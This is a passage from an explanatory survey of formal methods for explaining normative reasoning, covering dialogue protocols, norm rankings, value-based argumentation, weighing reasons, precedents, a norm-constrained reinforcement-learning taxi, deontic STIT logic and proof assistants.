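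The paper requires that nobody leave out a possible move, which it calls saturation. This is hard to achieve in real conversations, because people stop when they are satisfied or run out of time. If the officer doesn't think of No-erasure, the program has the last word after step 3 without having defended anything. To keep the guarantee, the program would have to work through the objections she missed and perhaps show her the important ones.

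A lost dialogue proves less than a won one because the program can lose even when a winning reply exists, as the bad choice in step 9 showed. The officer can conclude that the duty has no acceptable argument only if the program has tried its alternatives.

The result also doesn't guarantee that the listener understands, because all four conditions concern the arguments rather than what the officer believes at the end. If she stops replying because she can't follow the notation, the dialogue looks the same as if she had been convinced. The paper reports no implementation and no test with human participants, so how well such dialogues explain things to people is an open question.

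### Five challenges and the work since

One of the five challenges van Berkel and Straßer end with is telling the listener what kind of conflict she is facing. They contrast an exception, such as a parking ban that exempts medical personnel, with a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when another duty has been broken. In their example, people must not be late, but those who are late anyway must be no more than ten minutes late. In the erasure dialogue, the officer learns only that the lawfulness norm is "inapplicable", which could easily sound as if someone had waived it. Ciabattoni and colleagues' 2025 account uses more specific permissions to handle exceptions and detached obligations to handle breaches. A dialogue could use that difference to add "and the company still broke the rule", but their account does not include a dialogue.

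The second challenge is cognitive adequacy, which means fitting the explanation to the gap in the listener's understanding. The explainer has to question the listener, choose a strategy, keep some model of what she believes, and record what each side has committed itself to. The two sides may also start from different and incomplete information. Van Berkel and Sabatini note that existing work typically assumes that both sides already have all derivable arguments. They suggest, as a possibility for future research, using their search procedure to derive arguments during the conversation. A participant could then ask why an argument is or isn't derivable, and withdraw one that turns out not to be. The officer would also not have to produce step 6 unaided, which few compliance officers could do.

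She might also want to ask questions that the protocol has no move for. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), which discusses how artificial agents should answer for what they have done, includes "what if" questions as well as "why" questions. The officer could ask what would change if the company had a different norm or different information, in order to do better next time. The paper lists specifying such dialogues and finding a strategy for conducting them as challenges.

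A third difficulty arises when the two duties don't really conflict. At present, the officer fails to show a conflict and the dialogue ends as semi-successful. Van Berkel and Straßer would like the program to explain that the duties are compatible, and would like the officer to be able to withdraw or replace her counter-claim. Van Berkel and Sabatini's proposal would help with the withdrawal.

The definition of conflict is also too broad. Two arguments count as incompatible if no stable extension contains both. Suppose the officer asks why the company must log its decisions despite its duty to process data lawfully. These duties never conflict. But once the breach is a constraint, no extension contains an argument for lawful processing, so any such argument is incompatible with every other, including the one for logging. The dialogue therefore counts as fully successful even though it presents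 the officer with a conflict that doesn't exist. A better test would check whether the two duties still conflict when each is acceptable without the other.

The fourth challenge is to cover more kinds of norm, especially permissions and priorities between norms. Permissions are difficult to handle in argumentation graphs, where an argument becomes acceptable again once other arguments defeat its attackers. Van Berkel and Straßer warn that permissions generally don't reinstate obligations in this way. But they sometimes seem to, as when tax law overrides the duty to erase data and a new provision then permits small companies to discard their tax records. The duty to erase plausibly returns, since nothing now requires the company to keep the data. A program would need to distinguish these cases. LoDEx's publication list includes a 2026 paper by van Berkel and Josephine Dik, *Reasoning with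 Values in Norm-based Argumentation*, which adds values to arguments from norms. Van Berkel and Sabatini suggest extending their search procedure to preferences over norms.

Lawyers and ethicists often argue from earlier cases instead of general norms, and explaining their conclusions may require weighing reasons against each other. Luca Redondi addresses this in a 2025 extended abstract on a dialogue game for bioethics and in *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026), where precedents supply arguments that other arguments can defeat.

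Two further papers from the 2026 conference on Computational Models of Argument, both on LoDEx's list, apply dialogue to other tasks. *A Conversation-Based Approach to Doxastic and Deontic Inference*, by van Berkel, Blaž Istenič Urh and Isabella Cissel, covers inference about beliefs as well as obligations. *The Libra Dialogue Protocol for Comparative Deliberation*, by Luca Pasetto, Thomas Skafte, Leon van der Torre and Liuwen Yu, concerns deliberation, when people are still comparing their options. In the erasure case, deliberation would take place before anyone told the officer what she must do.

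## What explains the outcome when the norms alone do not settle it?

When the unlawfully processed data are also tax records, a preferred dialogue can defend erasure to one person and retention to another. Both sides have already cited every norm that applies, so the compliance officer needs a further reason to follow one norm rather than the other.

A program should look for such a reason only after checking what kind of conflict it has. If one norm is an exception to the other, or applies only because of a breach, the norms alone settle the conflict. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) presents a calculus that represents both these kinds of conflict, as well as dilemmas, and how they interact. The tax variant, as encoded so far, is a dilemma. Neither tax records nor unlawfully processed data are a special case of the other.

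### Ranking the norms

The simplest addition is a ranking of the norms, like the superiority relation in a rule engine. Fungwacharakorn, Tsushima and colleagues (2024), in *An Argumentative Approach for Explaining Preemption in Soft-Constraint Based Norms*, use one to explain pre-emption, in which a higher-ranked norm overrides a lower one as more facts emerge. Their example has three norms, given here with the most important first:

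1. If the other car is in a danger zone, do not overtake.
2. If the other car appears obstructed, overtake.
3. Do not overtake.

When norms can't all be satisfied together, the program may drop some of them. It searches for the best selections of norms that are consistent with the facts, comparing selections at the most important level first. An action is obligatory if it follows from the facts together with each best selection. Suppose the other car appears obstructed and is in a danger zone. Norms 1 and 2 then clash, so the program drops norm 2 and derives that the driver must not overtake.

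To explain this, the program repeats the calculation for every subset of the facts. Each result becomes an argument with three parts: the facts considered, the norms kept, and the verdict. One argument attacks another if it includes all of the other's facts plus at least one more, and reaches a different verdict. If a smaller addition of facts already produces the attacker's verdict, only the argument with the smaller addition attacks. In the example, the first argument is that drivers generally should not overtake. A second attacks it by adding that this car appears obstructed, so the driver should overtake. A third attacks the second by adding that the car is also in a danger zone, so the driver should not overtake.

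If the tax norm ranks above the erasure norm, the same method gives the officer this explanation: "The company processed the data unlawfully, so it must erase them. But they are also tax records, so it must keep them." The proof extracted from the rule engine left out the first sentence. A shorter explanation that mentions only the tax records also meets the definition, so a program would have to be written to choose the longer one.

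Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that every obligation and prohibition has such an explanation, provided that every maximal consistent set of norms and facts decides the question. They also point out that the converse fails, so an explanation can exist for a duty that does not hold. If the tax and erasure norms have the same rank, for example, a duty to erase and a duty to keep both have explanations, but neither duty holds. Read literally, the definition also accepts the overtaking exchange as an explanation of why the driver *must* overtake. A program therefore has to establish that a duty holds before explaining it. Explaining why something is not obligatory remains an open problem in this framework, because the alternative may be deliberately permitted or the norms may conflict.

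### Principles behind the norms

The officer may well ask why the tax norm ranks higher. LeSAC, the system that Zhe Yu and Yiwei Lu describe in *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic*, attaches legal or ethical principles to the norms and ranks those instead. It is meant for designers of autonomous vehicles, who have to justify their choices before there is any dispute. When two arguments conflict, LeSAC normally compares the principles behind the last norm used in each. An explanation for accepting a conclusion then contains:

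- the norms used in an argument for the conclusion, and the principle behind the last of them;
- the norms and last principle of an argument that defends the first one;
- any priorities among these principles.

Both arguments must belong to the same complete extension, a set of arguments that has no internal attacks and contains exactly the arguments it defends.

In one of the paper's examples, an autonomous car carrying a passenger, Roger, comes upon a dog in the road. Braking hard would endanger Roger. The car could instead swerve into a tree, which would damage the car, or into a street lamp, which would damage the lamp. The safety of citizens' lives ranks above the principle that an animal's life is worth more than property. LeSAC reasons as follows:

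1. Roger is a passenger and therefore a citizen whom the car must keep safe, so it must not brake hard.
2. The dog is alive, so the car must not hurt it, so it must brake hard.
3. Step 1 rests on the safety of citizens and step 2 on the value of animals, so step 1 prevails.
4. The car must not hurt the dog and need not brake hard, so it must swerve.
5. One norm now requires it to hit the tree and spare the lamp, and another requires the reverse. Both rest on the same principle, so the ranking can't decide between them.
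6. The manufacturer prefers the tree, because lamps are public property and a warranty or insurance can cover the car.

The formal explanation for hitting the tree contains the norms from steps 1, 4 and 5, the two principles and the priority between them. It omits the manufacturer's preference, the only reason for choosing the tree over the lamp, because the definition covers norms and principles and the preference is neither. Yu and Lu do mention the preference in their plain-language version, as a matter for the manufacturer's discretion.

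The explanation for not braking hard has a similar gap. It contains the principle about citizens' safety but not the priority that defeated the case for braking. The argument against braking defends itself, so the definition never brings in the principle on the losing side. In the tax variant, the explanation would therefore omit the erasure norm, as the rule engine's proof did. Yet Yu and Lu say that a legal explanation should contain reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Adding the last principles of the defeated arguments would fix this.

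LeSAC would also need a correction before it could handle the original erasure case. Under one of its rules, if α is obligatory and α implies β, then β is obligatory. In classical logic a false statement implies everything, so a duty that the company has already broken would make everything obligatory.

Principles do have an advantage over a bare ranking of norms because they carry over to new situations. In another of the paper's examples, a car has an accident with Roger and his dog inside, and the ranking favours protecting Roger. If an automated driver replaces Roger, and the law treats it as property rather than a living being, the same ranking favours the dog. The outcome changes because the driver is classified differently, so the explanation has to include that classification.

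### Values and audiences

In LeSAC, the ranking of principles is the same for everyone who uses the explanation. *Value-based Argumentation*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes an approach in which each argument promotes a value and each audience has its own ranking of values. An attack succeeds unless the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value. Suppose erasing the data promotes privacy and keeping them promotes tax collection. An audience will accept the argument for erasing the data if it ranks privacy higher, and the argument for keeping them if it ranks tax collection higher. An explanation should therefore name the audience whose ranking it uses.

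The key result of Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* is that some conclusions don't depend on the audience. This can happen in a small cycle where argument A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks A, with A and B promoting privacy and C promoting tax collection.

- If privacy ranks higher, C's attack on A fails. A therefore stands and defeats B, which leaves C without a successful attacker.
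- If tax collection ranks higher, B's attack on C fails, so C stands.

C is acceptable under either ranking of the values, whereas without values the three arguments would be deadlocked. A person who rejects the designer's ranking therefore still has to accept C, and a program could show her this.

These frameworks attach values to arguments without representing their internal structure. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, adds values to ASPIC+, on which LeSAC is based, and *Reasoning with Values in Norm-based Argumentation*, by van Berkel and Dik (2026), adds them to argumentation from norms. In the Deontic Argumentation Calculus, values could determine whether the tax norm displaces the erasure norm or the reverse, so the explanation would still identify the displaced norm.

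### Weighing reasons

With a strict ranking, no number of lesser considerations can outweigh a greater one. Judges in child custody cases don't usually reason like this. The law requires them to pursue the best interests of the child and leaves them to weigh factors such as emotional bonds, stability and schooling. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) models such decisions with a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker, in which every reason has two weights. The *justifying* weight pushes the option it supports towards being permissible, and the *requiring* weight pushes the alternative towards being impermissible. If a child is trapped in a burning building, the prospect of severe burns can justify staying outside without requiring it.

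An option is permissible compared with another if its justifying weight is at least as great as the other's requiring weight. It is permissible overall if it passes this test against every alternative. The custody example uses these numbers, which the paper offers only as an illustration:

| Reason | Supports | Compared with | Justifying | Requiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger bond with the father | Father | Mother | 7 | 3 |
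| Stronger bond with the father | Father | Shared custody | 5 | 3 |
| Better schools near the mother | Mother | Father | 6 | 2 |
| Better schools near the mother | Mother | Shared custody | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between the parents | Shared custody | Either parent alone | 1 | 4 |

The father passes against the mother (7 against 2) and against shared custody (5 against 4). The mother also passes against the father (6 against 3) and against shared custody (5 against 4). Shared custody fails against both, because its justifying weight of 1 is less than the father's requiring weight of 3 and the mother's of 2. In the corresponding argumentation framework, each parent's option attacks shared custody and nothing attacks either parent's option, so only those two options are permissible.

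The judge still has to choose, so Yu and colleagues compare the margins by which each parent passed. The father's margin over the mother is 7 − 2 = 5, and hers over him is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody. This answers the LoDEx project's question of why a court should entrust a child to its father rather than its mother. The answer is more candid than a ranking, because the mother learns that custody with her was also permissible and that the bond with the father decided the choice.

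But the result is only as reliable as the weights. If the justifying weight of the schools against the father were 9 instead of 6, the mother would win. If the justifying weight of cooperation were 3 instead of 1, shared custody would be permissible as well. An explanation that reported the values at which the outcome changes would show the mother which weight to dispute.

### Precedents

Lawyers often support a priority by citing an earlier decision. In one common formal model, a precedent consists of the facts of a case, the rule the court applied and the outcome. By deciding the case, the court ranks its reason above the losing side's reasons. Suppose a court has ruled that a company had to keep tax records despite having processed them unlawfully. A later court that follows this ranking has to decide a matching case the same way. It may decide differently if the new case includes a further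 reason to erase the data, such as that they concern a child's health.

In *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, Luca Redondi argues that precedents have a different role in ethics, where they support arguments without dictating the result. His calculus derives presumptive arguments from precedents, and formal argumentation determines which of them to accept. For example, a hospital ethics committee might once have respected a patient's refusal of treatment. When a similar patient refuses, the earlier case is a reason to respect that decision too, but someone can object that this patient is confused, or cite another case that supports the opposite decision. The explanation would consist of the precedent and the replies to any challenges to it. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) develops a framework for reasoning from precedents about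 duties in particular.

Cases can also provide the priorities and weights that the other methods need. Chorley and Bench-Capon built a system that constructs a theory from legal cases and turns it into program code, including the priorities the theory requires. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit combine weighted argumentation graphs with machine learning, using a set of cases to learn how reasons interact. Someone who doubts a weight obtained this way can at least ask which cases it came from.

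### Who chose the ranking?

An explanation that cites a ranking of norms may leave the ranking itself unjustified. The officer asks why she must keep the data and is told that the tax norm ranks higher. If she asks why it ranks higher, the answer may be that the encoder entered it that way. Yu and Lu say that their orderings "can be considered reasonable" in line with legal and ethical intuition, and offer no further argument. A designer could even choose the ranking to produce a desired outcome. If the manufacturer had preferred to save its car, LeSAC would have explained hitting the lamp with the same principles and the same priority between them, and only the final norm would have been different.

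The usual reply is that people can at least contest a ranking once it is explicit. Modgil and Bench-Capon formalize this idea in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*. In their framework, arguments can express preferences between other arguments, so the ordering of values can itself be the conclusion of an argument that somebody attacks. They also show how to rewrite the whole structure as an ordinary argumentation framework, so existing methods can evaluate the dispute about values along with the other arguments.

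How much this helps depends on the reasons available. The GDPR's exemption for legally required processing is a good reason for the tax norm's ranking. Once the encoder cites it, the conflict turns out to be an exception, and nobody needs to take the ranking on trust. For the street lamp, the only reason is the manufacturer's preference. An explanation should therefore give the source of each priority, whether a provision, a precedent or somebody's choice. People who argue about rankings may also disagree about how to rank their arguments, and no formal method guarantees that they will eventually agree.

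To contest a ranking, people also need a chance to be heard, and neither Roger nor the lamp's owner took part in the manufacturer's decision. *The Jiminy Advisor* addresses this with a "moral council" of stakeholders, which an artificial agent consults when at least one stakeholder considers a situation ethically sensitive. The stakeholders may follow different ethical theories or none, so a yes or no from each is not enough, and the paper rejects majority rule as a way to judge whether an action is moral.

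## How is an agent's action explained by the norms it was under?

So far the compliance officer has asked what the company must do, and she can then do it herself. When a robot or a program acts on its own, people usually ask afterwards why it did one thing rather than another. A list of its duties only partly explains this, because the agent may have broken a duty, or several actions may have complied equally well. In either case, its choice depended on something other than its duties.

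### Explaining what happened to a norm

Some early work explained the norms but not the agent's reasons. In *Graph-based Norm Explanation*, Croitoru, Oren and colleagues (2010) used diagrams to show system designers why a norm applied or why someone had violated it. *Graphical norms via conceptual graphs* (2012) gives a longer account that also covers permissions.

In its main example, a repair shop must mend each car within seven days of arrival, but has another seven days if there is a power failure. When a car arrives on day 12, the program copies the general norm and fills in the shop, the car and the date. It draws the copy as a tree, with one level for the condition that triggers the norm, one for what the norm requires and one for when it expires. Nodes are grey when their condition holds and black when it doesn't. The middle level has two nodes, "the car is repaired" and "it is before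 day 19". If both are black and no permission excuses the shop, it has violated the norm. If a permission does excuse it, the program gives the excused node a black centre and links it to the permission.

Such a diagram can expose a bad encoding. In another example, a rescue unit must travel to each casualty and either collect them or give them medicine, but it need not medicate the dead. Under the paper's method, a unit that does nothing about a dead casualty complies, because the permission excuses it from giving medicine and only one of the two alternatives is required. A designer who expected units to collect the dead could see from the marked node which permission to change. The only evidence Croitoru and colleagues give that users benefit is anecdotes from early trials.

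### Justifying a plan

In *Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2016) use a program to turn each of an agent's plans, goals and norms into an argument. Each goal that a plan misses and each norm that it violates attacks that plan. Goals and norms that can't be satisfied together attack each other, and the agent's preferences determine which of these attacks succeed. A plan is justified if its argument belongs to at least one preferred extension. If preferences don't determine which justified plan is best, the agent picks the one that achieves the most goals and, if there is a tie, the one that violates the fewest norms.

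In one example, an employee wants to go on strike, submit a report and obtain a certificate. One of the best plans achieves the strike and the certificate but breaks a duty to attend a meeting. The agent justifies this plan in a short dialogue. Asked why the plan leaves out the report, the agent replies that it achieves the strike, and a striker can't be in the office. Asked why the plan breaks the duty to attend the meeting, the agent replies that it complies with a conflicting duty to attend an interview.

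These replies show that the plan is defensible, but not that it is the best. By the paper's own criteria, a plan that submits the report instead of striking is equally good, but the agent never tells the person asking about the tie. The agent could have justified that other plan by reversing the first reply.

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) handles ties better. Its robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. It has a rule to leave the shop with as many items as possible and a more important rule never to leave with anything unpaid. It buys the glasses. To answer a "why" question, the program looks for an alternative plan that would have made the question's premise false, and compares the rules that each plan breaks. When asked why it didn't leave with both items, the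 robot describes paying for the watch and stealing the glasses, and explains that this would have broken a more important rule. When asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and on request it describes buying the watch instead.

The evaluation used ratings from 89 people, who read either these explanations, vague ones ("The alternative would have broken more important rules"), or near-literal translations of the logical formulas. The full explanations scored higher than both alternatives on whether readers understood what the robot was communicating and how it made decisions. They also scored higher on trust than the literal translations, but their lead over the vague statements was not statistically significant (p = .060). All three measures were based on readers' impressions, and the evaluation did not test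 whether readers could predict the robot's next choice.

Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot has computed its plan from the rules it cites, in a world where every action has a predictable result. Agents that learn from experience usually don't meet this condition.

### The Normative Narrator

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and gradually builds an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total future reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. Once trained, it takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates are numbers that contain no reference to norms, so a normative explanation has to come from somewhere else. In *Normative Narrator*, Neufeld and van Berkel (2026) get it from a separate program that restricts what the agent may do and explains the restriction.

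The program uses answer set programming, in which people describe a problem as a set of rules and a solver looks for answer sets. An answer set is a collection of statements that satisfies every rule and in which every statement is supported by the rules without circular reasoning. A rule can also depend on the absence of a statement, which makes the reasoning defeasible. For example, being at home counts as being safe if nothing indicates a flood risk.

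Two existing tools do most of the work. The solver deolingo adds obligations, prohibitions and permissions to answer set programming, and xclingo traces which rules produced a given statement. Each time the agent reaches a new situation, the narrator does the following:

1. It receives the situation and the actions available there.
2. For each action, it lists what would be true if the agent took that action.
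3. It adds the norms and some background knowledge, and deolingo computes an answer set for each action.
4. It counts the violations in each answer set.
5. It passes on only the actions with the fewest violations, and the agent has to choose one of these.

If Ans(*a*) is the answer set for action *a*, and F(*p*) means that *p* is forbidden, the number of violations is

Viol(*a*) = |{*p* : O(*p*) ∈ Ans(*a*) and *p* ∉ Ans(*a*)}| + |{*p* : F(*p*) ∈ Ans(*a*) and *p* ∈ Ans(*a*)}|.

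The first part counts unfulfilled obligations and the second counts broken prohibitions. If several actions tie and all of them violate a norm, the narrator can also compare the values that the violated norms promote. A second mode, for training, lets the agent choose any action but punishes it for choosing one outside the permitted set.

In the erasure case, keeping the data leaves two duties unfulfilled, to process lawfully and to erase, while erasing them leaves only the first unfulfilled. The narrator would therefore allow only erasure. If the data are also tax records that the company must keep, each action leaves two duties unfulfilled, and the decision depends on the values.

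### A taxi in a hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel tested the narrator on a standard simulated taxi, which earns its reward by delivering a passenger. They added a shelter, a home that may be at risk of flooding, and weather that can turn into a hurricane. A hurricane counts as an emergency, and the shelter counts as a safe place. The taxi has four duties, two of them contrary-to-duty obligations. During an emergency, a permission lifts the duty to be at the destination.

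After two million training steps, the researchers ran 100 episodes with and without the narrator. These are the average numbers of violations:

| Duty | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| In an emergency, be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| If not there, head towards one | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| With a passenger, be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| If not there, head towards it | 0.39 | 0.0 |

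The narrator eliminated violations of both duties to head somewhere, which the taxi can fulfil with its next move. It can't eliminate violations of the duties to be somewhere, because a taxi that has just picked up a passenger is already violating the duty to be at the destination. Violations of that duty more than doubled, perhaps because detours keep passengers in the taxi for longer. The average total number of violations still fell by about 29 per cent, from 20.03 to 14.22.

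Deliveries fell much further, from 98 to 55 per cent of episodes. According to the paper, the taxi sometimes waited so long in a safe place that time ran out before it could pick up or drop off the passenger. Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad it is to drive through a hurricane, which the simulation doesn't measure.

### Why west rather than east?

In the paper's sample explanation, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi goes west, towards the shelter, and the passenger wants to know why. The answer gives reasons first and then replies to objections, a two-tier structure that van Berkel and Straßer took from Ralph Johnson for their dialogues.

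The first tier lists, for every available action, the facts about the situation, the facts that follow from constitutive norms (such as "this is an emergency"), the duties in force and the number of violations. The paper gives the total of three for going west, and the rest of the comparison follows from the norms:

| Duty | West | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Broken | Broken | Broken |
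| Head towards safety | Fulfilled | Broken | Broken |
| Be at the destination | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Head towards the destination | Broken | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |

The second tier begins with xclingo's trace, which follows each duty back to its source. The taxi fulfilled its duty to head towards safety by driving towards the shelter. It had that duty because it was not yet safe, it had to be safe because there was an emergency, and there was an emergency because of the hurricane. The trace similarly links the unfulfilled duty to head for the hotel to the presence of a passenger.

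Since all three actions tie, the second tier ends with a comparison of values. Going west promotes Safety and opposes Duty (doing one's job), while going east or north promotes Duty and opposes Safety. Safety ranks above Duty, so the taxi had to go west.

The printed rule for this last step doesn't quite give that result. Under the rule, an action opposes Safety if it violates the duty to be at a safe place. All three actions violate that duty, because none of them gets the taxi to safety in one move. To separate west from east, the rule has to refer to the duty to head towards safety. The same problem would arise in the tax variant of the erasure case if the encoder assigned privacy to both the lawfulness norm and the erasure norm. The company can't undo its unlawful processing, so even erasing the data would count as opposing privacy.

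The sample explanation also uses different norms from the experiment. Neufeld and van Berkel removed the emergency permission to create a conflict that values would have to resolve. With the permission in force, going west violates one duty and going east violates two, so counting violations is enough to choose west. The explanation to the passenger would then be that the duty to reach the hotel was suspended during the hurricane, which is simpler than an appeal to values.

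### What decided, and what the explanation covers

When only one action remains after the count and the ranking, the explanation gives the full reason for the choice, because the agent had no alternative. When several remain, the agent chooses between them using its learned estimates, which the explanation doesn't cover. On a calm day, for example, east and north might both lead towards the hotel, and the passenger couldn't learn from the explanation why the taxi went north. The explanation leaves out more in the training mode, because the agent can then accept a punishment and take an action outside the permitted set.

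Agents sometimes learn to violate a norm now to avoid more violations later. The violation count covers only the next action, so it cannot explain this behaviour. Explaining it would require comparing expected violations over whole courses of action, which Neufeld and van Berkel leave to future work.

All violations count equally, however serious, and values matter only in a tie. Suppose someone adds a rule against leaving the booked route. Going west now involves four violations and going east involves three, so the narrator rules out the shelter before it compares the options on Safety. Splitting one duty into two has the same effect as doubling its weight. Kasenberg and colleagues avoid this by giving each rule a weight and a priority. Oren (2013), in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, prefers courses of action without a given violation to those with it, but deliberately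 does not prefer fewer violations to more, because other factors, such as how long a violation lasts, might also matter.

Whoever supplies the norms also writes the sentences in the trace, one for each rule. xclingo prints a rule's sentence when the rule applies, so a careless sentence can misdescribe a correct derivation. The paper reports no test with users, so there is no evidence yet on whether passengers would understand or accept the explanation.

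### Duties tied to choices

The narrator's duties describe how things should be, such as the taxi being at a safe place, without specifying who has to bring this about. With one taxi this hardly matters, but with several agents it does. STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", represents agents' choices explicitly, and its deontic version ties obligations to them. It has three main operators:

- [*i*]*p* means that agent *i* sees to it that *p*, so *i*'s choice guarantees *p* whatever the others do.
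- □*p* means that *p* is settled, and nobody's choice can change it.
- ⊗ᵢ*p* means that agent *i* ought to see to it that *p*.

A model describes a single moment as a set of possible worlds. Each agent's choices divide these worlds into groups, and choosing narrows the possibilities to one group. Any combination of the agents' choices must be possible. The model marks at least one group for each agent as best, and ⊗ᵢ*p* is true when *p* holds in every world in agent *i*'s best groups.

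*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* gives the example of two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other in Britain. Each can keep left or right, and they collide if one keeps left and the other right. The law makes keeping left the best choice for both, so Jade ought to see to it that she rides on the left. In this model she has no duty to see to it that there is no collision, because Kai could still cause one by riding on the right. If they crash, an explanation in these terms can identify which of them broke a duty.

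### Checking compliance by searching for a proof

Lyon and van Berkel's procedure takes any formula of this logic and returns either a proof or a countermodel. It works backwards from the formula, in effect trying to describe a situation in which the formula is false, and adds possible worlds as needed. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the failed attempts together form a proof. If an attempt runs out of steps without reaching a contradiction, its worlds form a countermodel. Some searches would add worlds forever, so to guarantee that the search ends, the procedure stops expanding a world once an earlier one on the same path carries the same statements.

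To check whether an action complies with an agent's duties, the procedure searches for a duty *not* to perform that action. Checking only whether the action is consistent with the duties would miss violations, because a duty and its violation don't contradict each other. For example, Jade can have a duty to ride on the left and still ride on the right. If the procedure finds a proof of a duty not to perform the action, the action doesn't comply, and the proof shows why. If it finds a countermodel, the action complies, and the countermodel shows a way of performing it while fulfilling every duty.

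Suppose Yara has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon and considers driving to him. Nothing she knows implies a duty not to drive, so driving complies. The countermodel contains a possible world in which she drives and arrives on time, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that she will. If she learns that roadworks will make her late, the same search yields a proof that she ought not to drive. Like the unstable explanations from the rule engine, a certificate of compliance can fail when new facts come in.

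The same procedure can test whether an agent has a particular duty. If walking is only one of the ways Yara can arrive before noon, she has no duty to walk, and the countermodel includes a world in which she arrives on time by other means. If walking is the only way, the procedure proves that she must walk.

The procedure can also check whether an agent can fulfil all her duties. Yara has also promised Lisa that she will collect a package before the post office closes at noon, and she doesn't have time to keep both promises. The procedure derives a contradiction, because the logic requires that every agent has at least one choice that fulfils all her duties. This proves that the promises conflict, but it doesn't help Yara decide which one to keep. The check has to come first, because everything follows from contradictory premises, including a duty not to drive.

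Deontic STIT can't yet handle the erasure case properly, because Lyon and van Berkel leave conditional obligations to future work. Someone encoding the norms could use an ordinary "if … then" and derive the duty to erase, but the keeping rule would then be redundant, as in standard deontic logic. The procedure also has no implementation yet, and its proofs may include unnecessary premises. Lyon and van Berkel intend the proofs for experts, so the compliance officer would still need someone to translate them.

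## What does a proof assistant check?

A bug in a rule engine or a solver can produce a derivation that looks sound but isn't, so anyone who relies on a program's explanation also relies on its code. With a proof assistant, there is much less code to trust. A person states a theorem and the main steps of its proof, automatic tools fill the gaps, and a small core of the program, the kernel, checks every inference.

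### How interactive proof works

Most of the work on norms uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for classical higher-order logic (HOL). This logic allows statements about all properties and functions, as well as about all individuals. In Isabelle, a theorem is a data object that only the kernel can create, by applying basic rules of inference. A bug outside the kernel may make a proof fail, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem.

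Two tools do most of the automatic work:

- Sledgehammer searches for proofs. It sends the statement to several external provers, along with facts that might help. If a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer suggests a one-line command that names the facts needed. One of Isabelle's own methods then builds a proof from those facts, and the kernel checks it, so nobody has to trust the external prover.
- Nitpick searches for models. It can show that some premises are consistent by finding a situation in which they are all true, or show that a conclusion doesn't follow by finding a countermodel. The kernel doesn't check these models, but users can inspect them.

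A proof or a countermodel settles a question, but a failed search doesn't. No procedure can decide for every HOL statement whether it is provable, so Sledgehammer may have run out of time before finding a proof. Nitpick tries only finite models. Benzmüller and colleagues, in their paper on designing normative theories, mention a student who encoded a temporal version of STIT logic and got no useful answers from the model finder because that logic requires infinite models.

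### Defining a deontic logic inside HOL

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in notion of obligation. LogiKEy, the method that Benzmüller and colleagues present in the same paper, adds one by defining it in HOL. The work has three layers, and each uses the one before it:

| Layer | Contents | Erasure case |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Definitions of "obligatory", "permitted" and so on | Åqvist's system E, for example |
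| Normative theory | The norms, written in that logic | The lawfulness, keeping and erasure rules |
| Application | A concrete situation and questions about it | Unlawful processing: must the company erase the data? |

If the answers are unacceptable, the developer can go back and change the norms, or even the logic. The definition of system E takes about 30 lines. These are the ones behind "obligatory given", slightly simplified:

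```
σ        =  i ⇒ bool
R        :: i ⇒ i ⇒ bool
opt<φ>   ≡  λv. φ(v) ∧ (∀x. φ(x) ⟶ v R x)
φ ⊆ ψ    ≡  ∀x. φ(x) ⟶ ψ(x)
○<ψ|φ>   ≡  λw. opt<φ> ⊆ ψ
```

1. The letter *i* stands for the type of possible worlds. A sentence has type σ, which means that it is a function from worlds to true or false. "The company erases the data" is true at some worlds and false at others.
2. R is the betterness ranking, and *v* R *x* means that *v* is at least as good as *x*. The file assumes nothing else about R.
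3. The third line picks out the best φ-worlds. A world *v* is one of them if φ is true there and *v* is at least as good as every φ-world. The symbol λ*v* introduces a function that takes a world *v* as its input.
4. The fourth line says that every φ-world is also a ψ-world.
5. The last line combines these: ψ is obligatory given φ if every best φ-world is a ψ-world. The world *w* doesn't appear on the right, because the ranking is the same from every world. A conditional obligation therefore holds at all worlds or at none.

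Once these lines are in place, Sledgehammer and Nitpick work for system E without any new software. Developers can also compare definitions. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2024) encodes a second reading of "best", on which a φ-world is best if no φ-world is strictly better. Nitpick finds a countermodel with a single world to the claim that the two readings always agree. The world in it is not at least as good as itself, which system E allows. On the first reading, there is therefore no best world and everything is obligatory. The same world is best on the second reading because no world is strictly better.

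In system E, both readings make the same formulas valid, but they differ when the ranking is transitive. On the first reading, transitivity alone yields system G's principle that an obligation still holds when we learn something the norms permitted, while the second reading also requires the worlds to be comparable. Anyone who appeals to "the best worlds" in an explanation therefore needs to say which reading they are using.

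Parent and Benzmüller also describe a case in which a failed search could mislead. On the second reading, if the ranking is transitive, the three judgements in Parfit's population puzzle can all be true only in an infinite model. Nitpick could never find such a model, so a user might wrongly conclude that the judgements contradict each other.

### What a faithfulness proof establishes

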